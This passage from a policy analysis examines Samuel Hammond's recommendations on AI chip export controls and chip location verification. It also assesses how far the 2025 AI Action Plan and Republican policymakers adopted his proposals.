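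Chinese companies can also rent time on controlled chips in other countries without importing them, and Hammond's advice on this changed. In July 2023 he opposed denying Chinese firms access to American cloud services. He reasoned that if they trained models on servers in the United States, American law would apply to the training and Chinese cloud companies might lose business. In 2025 he wanted the government to treat remote access to controlled chips in other countries as an illegal export. The two positions are compatible, because the United States has much less control over a server in Malaysia than over one in Virginia. But he left open whether he would still welcome Chinese customers for servers in the United States.

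The Trump administration blocked China's remote access to the latest chips in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). By then, officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that sells computing power to Chinese firms, for possibly diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China.

### How timing can locate a chip

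Hammond wanted BIS to keep a central registry of exported chips and to study a way of checking that each one is where it should be. He described the method in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025). A chip exchanges messages with a dozen or more servers in known places, and the delays show roughly where it is, because no signal travels faster than light. A secure version of one exchange could work like this:

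1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. The signature identifies the chip, and the new number stops anyone from reusing an old reply.
3. The server stops the clock, multiplies the time by the speed of the signal, and divides by two because the signal went both ways.

Suppose a company has a license to use chips in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets a reply after 5 milliseconds. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km per second:

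- 200,000 km/s × 0.005 s ÷ 2 = 500 km

The chip is therefore no more than 500 km from Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fiber, and about 17 even at the full speed of light.

The response time gives only a maximum distance. A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one could come from almost anywhere, because busy networks, indirect cables and slow processing all add delay. Using several servers narrows the area, and software can then estimate a position from typical delays. Hammond gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles and concludes that the method identifies the right country almost perfectly. That is plausible for telling Malaysia from China, but less certain for a data center in northern Vietnam, near the Chinese border, because half of the estimates are off by more than about 60 miles.

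A smuggler can only lengthen a chip's response time, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot respond fast enough to seem close to Singapore. The smuggler could still steal the chip's key and have a computer in Malaysia respond in its place, or block the messages and blame a network failure. Hammond accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but he thinks a large data center would struggle to fake thousands of locations. The check also doesn't detect remote use, so a chip in Malaysia passes even if a Chinese company is renting it.

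The Chip Security Act would require makers of advanced AI chips to provide, before export, some way to verify the chips' location, but it does not specify a method. Hammond thinks a standard software update could be enough for Nvidia, and points to a small team that built a working prototype for the H100 in a few weeks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that a required tracking feature would give attackers a new vulnerability to exploit. Hammond responds to a different concern, saying that the bill calls for neither GPS tracking nor "kill switches". In 2023 he suggested a more intrusive measure, software that could remotely slow the connections between chips in an undisclosed data center.

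### The dispute over Nvidia's sales

The administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, a month after Hammond asked for controls, but later reversed the decision. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips there in return for 15% of the revenue. Trump had first asked for 20%, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). Hammond called the reversal "a betrayal of Trump's own stated policy for American AI dominance", as AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America’s AI Edge* reports.

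Nvidia and the White House adviser David Sacks argued that a ban would give the Chinese market to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes how this reasoning could lead the United States to let Nvidia sell better and better chips as Huawei improves. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes a case that does not depend on Nvidia's interests, arguing that a shortage of American chips will push China to develop its own more effectively.

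Hammond answered that Huawei could not fill the gap. He cited a Commerce Department estimate that its manufacturer, SMIC, could make only 200,000 of Huawei's best chips, the Ascend 910C, while Nvidia's manufacturer planned more than 10 million in 2026. Even if SMIC doubled its output, it would make 4% as many. His argument is strong for the next year or two but weaker for the next ten, the period Brookings is worried about. By April 2026 he was citing reports that Huawei would make 750,000 of a newer chip that year, which he put at less than 1% of American-designed output after adjusting for quality. Production seems to have grown faster than the doubling in his earlier example, though the totals are not strictly comparable because the chips differ.

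Hammond's tone toward Trump changed in November 2025, when the president said he would not let other countries have the most advanced chips. Nvidia had proposed a Chinese version of its newest generation, Blackwell. This chip, the B30A, was half of Nvidia's best chip at half the price, so Chinese firms could have bought two. In *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing*, published in The American Conservative, Hammond said Trump had passed the test "with flying colors". He was much harder on Nvidia, accusing it of using patriotic language to get a policy that helped its shareholders but hurt the country. He also wrote that Nvidia representatives had contacted him after he wrote about smuggling and insisted that not one chip had been smuggled into China.

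A month later the administration allowed sales of the H200, which is more powerful than the H20 but older than Blackwell. ABC News, citing a House committee's figures, reported that by May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. But in July a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing was also restricting imports. When it admitted the first H200s in August, ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their allowances outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

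China's own limits on American chips undermine the main argument for selling them, because a government that turns the chips away is unlikely to let its companies stay dependent on them. The limits also complicate the case against selling, because they meant that the sales did less damage than Hammond had feared.

In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older chips needed no further restrictions. Blackwell chips remained off limits, but officials worried that Chinese firms had bought some through subsidiaries abroad (Stanciuc, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, 2026). BIS confirmed in May that sales to such subsidiaries need a license.

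### Controls on chipmaking machines

If China learns to make enough good chips, limits on Nvidia's exports will matter much less. In November 2025, Hammond's colleague Dean Ball, who had helped draft the Action Plan, told a House subcommittee that the United States had restricted advanced chips but left large gaps in the controls on "the machines that make the machines" (Ball 2025, *Export Control Loopholes*).

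Ball's main example was deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, which prints circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all of the machines for this, and the Netherlands allows some sales to Chinese factories that make older kinds of chip. Ball said that buyers stockpile the machines or move them to advanced production, and that every Huawei chip depends on them. American firms that make other equipment lose sales to Japanese competitors that face looser rules. He called this "the worst of both worlds" because the policy hurts American companies and does not work. He wanted to try diplomacy with allies first. If that did not succeed soon, he wanted to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American controls to foreign goods made with American technology.

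Five months later, Hammond and Daniel King, a research fellow at FAI, recommended almost the same thing in *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece in America’s AI Export Control* (FAI, 2026). The bill would ban sales of DUV immersion machines and other critical tools to anywhere in China, so that buyers could not use front companies to get around a blacklist. It would also stop suppliers from repairing and updating machines at five Chinese chip companies, including Huawei and SMIC. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, with a possible 90-day extension. After that, the Commerce Department would have to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule.

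The two positions are compatible. Ball asked Congress to close the gaps in the controls, although FAI's year-end summary of his testimony stresses the cost to American firms and could give the impression that he wanted looser controls. King and Hammond go further on two points. They set a legal deadline for the diplomacy that Ball left to policymakers' judgment. They also support a countrywide ban, while Ball left open whether China should be able to make older chips for cars and appliances. The ban would largely settle that question because the same DUV machines make both older and advanced chips.

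Persuading the allies may be the hardest part. CNAS (2026) reports that they resent giving up Chinese revenue while American firms are still allowed to sell some advanced AI chips there. The H200 sales, which Hammond's side of the debate opposed, therefore also weaken the diplomacy the MATCH Act depends on. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) attributes Congress's enthusiasm to lobbying, and cites a Reuters report that the American memory chipmaker Micron was pushing for the bill. Such lobbying is a reason to examine who benefits from the bill, but it does not answer the point about ASML's machines.

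The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026 and the MATCH Act 36–8 in April. In August, Hammond and leaders of two conservative groups, American Compass and Heritage Action, asked House leaders to put both into the annual defense bill. Their letter, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), says that a Senate amendment reportedly included both, with a stronger version of the MATCH Act. By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The dispute continued in mid-November, when Tiahrt's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) urged members to pass the bill without provisions that would hurt the AI chip industry.

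## How far the AI Action Plan and Republican policymakers followed his advice

Since 2025, Republicans have acted on many of the subjects Hammond writes about, sometimes in the way he wanted. A House committee approved both chip bills he supports, and the Action Plan contains several measures that resemble his proposals.

Hammond influenced a policy if it would have been different without him. Comparing his proposals with the government's can show that they wanted the same thing, and hearings, meetings and shared employers can show that he had access to officials. Publicity shows only that journalists and audiences paid attention to him. Establishing influence requires stronger evidence, such as an official who names him as the source of an idea, a draft that changed after he objected to it, or a proposal so unusual that it could hardly have come from anyone else.

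### The comment beside the Plan

The table compares nine of Hammond's requests from the comment the Foundation for American Innovation published in March 2025 with the Plan of July 2025. The Plan's text comes from *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the copy in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies.

| Subject | Hammond's request | Action Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific datasets | Require data-sharing plans in all grant proposals; use open licenses | Researchers disclose some datasets that AI models use; reviewers credit past data releases | Partly adopted |
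| Automated labs | Energy Department builds robotic labs for $20–40 million | Several agencies invest in automated labs for many sciences | Adopted |
| Open models | Favor open source in procurement; certify American open models for export | Encourage open models, especially in smaller firms; no certification | Partly adopted |
| CAISI testing | Voluntary tests for national security risks, including foreign open models | CAISI tests frontier models with their developers and assesses adversaries' models | Adopted |
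| Location verification | Feasibility study and a central registry of exported chips | Explore location features with industry; no registry | Partly adopted |
| Displaced workers | Open dislocated-worker services to people in jobs at high risk of automation | Help states identify eligible workers; explain how to use funds for those at risk | Partly adopted |
| Mandatory disclosure | Companies developing the most capable models must inform the government | No such duty | Absent |
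| AI Operations Center | Monitor frontier developers around the clock | No such center | Absent |
| Surveillance safeguards | Review how existing regulation could enable mass surveillance by AI | Privacy language for scientific data; no review | Absent |

The administration mostly accepted requests to fund, study or test something. It left out the ones that would have forced AI companies to hand over information or limited the government's use of AI.

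The administration probably left out the disclosure rule deliberately. The rule would have revived part of Biden's executive order, which the Plan's first section describes as the start of "an onerous regulatory regime". Yet the administration was willing to impose requirements elsewhere. The Plan requires federally funded research institutions to use synthetic DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government is supposed to enforce this instead of taking the institutions' word.

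The Plan also adopted only some of Hammond's requests that are not in the table. It includes new exemptions from environmental review for data centers and offers federal land for building them, but it does not create 5 GW zones or a "Data Center Czar". It sets no limits on Nvidia's H20 chip or on Chinese use of chips in other countries. Its "AI procurement toolbox", which would let any agency choose among several models, closely resembles Hammond's idea of approving a few general-purpose models for the whole government. He had wanted DOGE to drive adoption, but the Plan gives the main coordinating role to a council of the agencies' chief AI officers.

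### Hammond's own verdict

Hammond called the Plan "a giant leap in the right direction" in a response the Foundation for American Innovation published the next day. He said three of its science measures were in line with his comment: opening federal datasets, investing in automated labs, and supporting focused research organizations, which pursue scientific goals outside the usual university grant system. He said the policy on open models paralleled his own, but called the passage on location verification only "a nod" to that approach. He gave his colleague Thomas Hochman the credit for permitting and federal land.

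His main criticism was the lack of a strategy on privacy and surveillance. The complaint is fair, and it shows that he was willing to criticize the administration for ignoring a proposal.

Hammond credited the Plan with more oversight than its wording supports. He described a new information-sharing center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, as a way for the leading AI companies to report incidents promptly to the government. In the Plan, the center's job is to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors. The Foundation for American Innovation later told its supporters that the Plan reflected its recommendations on "strengthening oversight of frontier AI companies". The Plan did reflect its recommendations on voluntary testing, but it omitted both measures that would have given the government a right to current information from developers.

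Hammond also thought the Plan's program for "full-stack AI export packages" echoed "The Closing Window to Win", a paper by his colleagues. Under the program, groups of companies would propose bundles of American chips, models, software and standards, and federal agencies would help sell the chosen bundles abroad. Hammond did not explain how the paper might have reached the drafters, and any credit would belong to his colleagues. After the Plan came out, FAI published *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), by four outside scholars, which repeats the earlier title in its summary and argues that market forces alone will probably not make American AI the world's default.

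### Whether the matches came from him

The government received 10,068 valid responses to its request for advice on the Plan, according to NITRD, the federal office that collected them. If only 1% asked for automated labs, about 100 respondents could claim the same success as Hammond.

The response from the Institute for Progress (2025), another Washington think tank, overlaps heavily with Hammond's. It also proposes "Special Compute Zones," under the same name, for clusters of at least 5 GW, with a czar to run the effort. Both comments propose using the same two parts of the Defense Production Act and cite the same emergency provision in the environmental review rules. Hammond and the Institute for Progress both called for national security testing by the AI Safety Institute, controls on the H20, more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, and rewards for reporting smuggling. The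 Institute for Progress also wanted chips to carry location checks before smaller buyers in suspected smuggling hubs could import them in large numbers.

The two think tanks were already working together. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q1 2025* (2025) reports that in the same quarter, Hochman co-wrote a paper on environmental review with Aidan Mackenzie of the Institute for Progress, and the two organizations held a joint happy hour. Some of the shared proposals may therefore have come from the same conversations, and giving Hammond sole credit for any of them would be arbitrary.

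Hammond also proposed an Operations Center, a disclosure rule based on measured capabilities, a review of surveillance, and an export promotion role for the AI Safety Institute. The Institute for Progress asked for none of these, so they would be easier to trace to him, but none appears in the Plan.

Hammond's advice on displaced workers is the best remaining candidate for influence on the Plan. He asked the Labor Department to clarify who qualifies for dislocated-worker services, to direct local boards toward short courses in AI skills, and to fund retraining experiments under its existing powers. He also mentioned the states' "rapid response" programs, which help workers during layoffs. The Plan includes guidance on who counts as an eligible dislocated worker and on using Rapid Response funds to train people at risk, as well as retraining pilots under existing law. The Institute for Progress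 comment has nothing similar. Still, these are standard parts of federal employment law, and any specialist in job training could have suggested the same combination. Hammond did not claim credit for this match, and he connected the Plan's worker policies with Vice President Vance.

Hammond had argued for the science proposals on February 4, 2025, two days before the government asked for comments, in his written testimony to the House Science Committee, *The State of U.S. Science and Technology* (Hammond, 2025). He said that federal research had become slow and bureaucratic. In 1980 the National Institutes of Health funded twice as many researchers under 40 as over 50, but now it gives five times as many grants to the older group. He wanted to move some federal money from universities to focused research organizations, and to use the Energy Department's materials data to train AI models that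 would run "self-driving labs".

He testified alongside a former director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to the House Science Committee's *The State of U.S. Science and Technology* (2025). The hearing gave him access to Congress and put his ideas on record before the drafting began. But the Energy Department was already planning AI models for materials science, as his own comment acknowledged. Together, the similarities on science make his influence more plausible than any one of them would alone, but they don't show that OSTP got the ideas from him.

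### Dean Ball and the drafting

Hammond's closest connection to the Plan is Dean Ball, its main staff author. Ball was a non-resident senior fellow at FAI in early 2025 and joined OSTP in mid-April, a month after comments on the Plan closed. He announced his departure on August 11, and OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, thanked him for his "tremendous work on the AI Action Plan", according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. FAI announced his return as a senior fellow the same day. In July 2026 he was moving to OpenAI as head of strategic futures while keeping a non-resident post at FAI, according to Drayson in *Updates from the AI Team*.

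Dean Ball's work at OSTP should not be treated as FAI's, because his first stint at FAI was short and he had already worked for several other organizations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025) lists the Hoover Institution, the Manhattan Institute and the Mercatus Center among his earlier employers.

Soon after he left, Ball described the drafting in a Statecraft interview, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. For most of the process he "held the pen", which meant he decided what to do when agencies wanted conflicting changes. By late April, the draft was about 75% similar to the published Plan. He then spent two and a half months negotiating with agencies, and sent each one only the passages that concerned it. White House offices saw the whole text about a month before release.

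On this timetable, a public comment could have shaped the main structure only in the six weeks or so between the deadline and the late April draft. Ball was at OSTP for only about the last two of those weeks, and he did not say how much text existed when he arrived. He found a small number of the comments extremely useful, citing the detailed ones on power for data centers as an example. Hammond wrote about that subject, but so did many others, and Ball named no comment from FAI.

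Ball also told Statecraft that he had done most of his research for the Plan before he joined the White House, so if Hammond influenced him, it was probably earlier, when they were both at FAI. On one documented occasion, in the first quarter of 2025, Hammond was a guest on Ball's podcast, *AI Summer*, to discuss how to get the government ready for AI. Ball had therefore heard Hammond's case for government adoption within a few months of writing the Plan's section on it, though he may well have agreed with it already.

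Hammond and Ball have little other documented work together. Both spoke at the Ashby Workshops, an invitation-only AI conference, in early 2026, but FAI's updates list no paper they co-wrote. Hammond has written with several FAI colleagues, including Jon Askonas, Farrell Gregory, Daniel King and Blaine Dillingham, and with Justin Bullock and Seb Krier from outside FAI.

Ball also differed from Hammond on some of the proposals they are supposed to share. He was glad that the administration had reduced the emphasis on federal land for data centers to what he called "10%". He did not think land was holding up construction, and he expected the government to be a bad landlord. He thought there was a "legitimate case" for selling China more chips, as long as Washington set clear limits on their number and quality. Hammond was confident about location verification, but Ball said he lacked the technical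 knowledge to judge whether it would work or create a security weakness, which is why the Plan only tells officials to explore it.

### Other routes into the administration

Kratsios, a former FAI board member, is a more senior connection than Ball. He had left the board by the time the Senate confirmed him as OSTP's director in March 2025, and Zach Graves led a coalition letter supporting his nomination. A board member would normally know what an institute's economist was writing, so Kratsios was unusually likely to recognize Hammond's name when his office received Hammond's comment. No public account describes Kratsios asking for a change because of the comment.

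FAI also trains people who may later make policy. In early 2025 it announced the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, a part-time course for policy staff in Washington. The blog Astral Codex Ten presented the fellowship as a joint project of Hammond and FAI. The first group met that summer for six weeks of seminars and simulations, plus a weekend retreat. FAI says two fellows took AI roles at the White House, but it did not name them or describe their duties.

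The fellowship came too late to have shaped the Plan, since most of the text was ready in April. It could matter more for how agencies carry the Plan out. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (2026), the second group had 20 fellows from think tanks, government, industry and academia, and FAI also helps run a network of almost 40 AI policy professionals with the Center for a New American Security and the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Graduates may have learned to take Hammond's concerns seriously, but applicants are often interested in them already.

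Hammond has also looked for support among populist Republicans. The Foundation for American Innovation reported that in the last quarter of 2025 he discussed AI and competition with China on *WarRoom*, the program of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The interview came after the Plan's release, so it could only have affected later decisions. It gave him a chance to present chip controls to Trump's supporters as a nationalist cause, against the arguments of Nvidia and some White House advisers.

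### Press attention and officials' own words

Several outlets covered FAI's rise in 2025. The Information listed it among the most important think tanks for the technology industry, and Fortune covered the Action Plan comments by Hammond and his colleague Joshua Levine. Besides the profile in Inc., Politico published what FAI described as a short profile about its influence on AI. This coverage is good evidence that people in Washington and Silicon Valley saw FAI as important. That reputation can help its staff get meetings, but it belongs to the whole institute and does not connect Hammond to a particular decision.

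Reporting on the White House gives the central role in AI policy to people other than Hammond. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, both from Silicon Valley, as key architects of the administration's AI agenda. With Sacks stepping back and Krishnan preparing to leave, Axios found influence passing to a wider group of officials and aides, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. As an outside economist, Hammond would have needed to persuade some of these people, and Sacks disagreed with him about chip sales to China.

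Republican officials have credited some of Hammond's colleagues more explicitly than they have credited him. In early 2025 Utah passed a law on flexible air permits that Hochman had testified for, and State Representative Tyler Clancy publicly thanked him by name. FAI also says that Governor Spencer Cox's first executive order of the session drew directly on its guide to state permitting. In 2026 a House committee's report on labor spending encouraged training for the trades that build data centers, as King had recommended. The air permit law is the best documented case, because the credit comes from a lawmaker who worked on the bill.

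FAI readily tells its supporters when officials praise its work, but its updates for the quarter when Hammond filed his comment and the quarter when the Plan came out quote no official who credits him with a decision on AI. This is weak evidence against his influence, because officials sometimes use advice without acknowledging it, and the rules for comments allowed them to.

Hammond had been recommending closer monitoring for nearly three years when Trump officials changed their views after the Mythos announcement in April 2026. He may have helped prepare some of them to understand the news, but the model's abilities seem to have persuaded them more than his arguments did.

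### The essay on think tanks

Hammond's Palladium essay, published that same month, offers an explanation for this record. He described American think tanks as "holding tanks" for party officials who are out of power. Ball's moves from FAI to OSTP and back fit that description well. Hammond also wrote that conservative think tanks had largely regrouped around a new Trump-aligned elite by the start of the second term, which fits Kratsios's earlier seat on the board.

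Ball's account only partly supports the essay's claim that power has moved from agency experts to political appointees. As an appointee, he had wide freedom to design the process, and he deliberately limited what career staff could comment on. But agencies and public commenters still had some influence, though less than before. He negotiated with the agencies for longer than it took to produce the main draft, and he learned from public comments sent in by strangers.

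In an interview about the essay with the Capital Research Center, Hammond complained that think tanks and their funders had become a "parallel political process" outside democratic control. Ball said this happens because the White House works too fast to develop new ideas, so people have to arrive with finished ones. Many of those ideas will come from places like FAI, where voters have no say.
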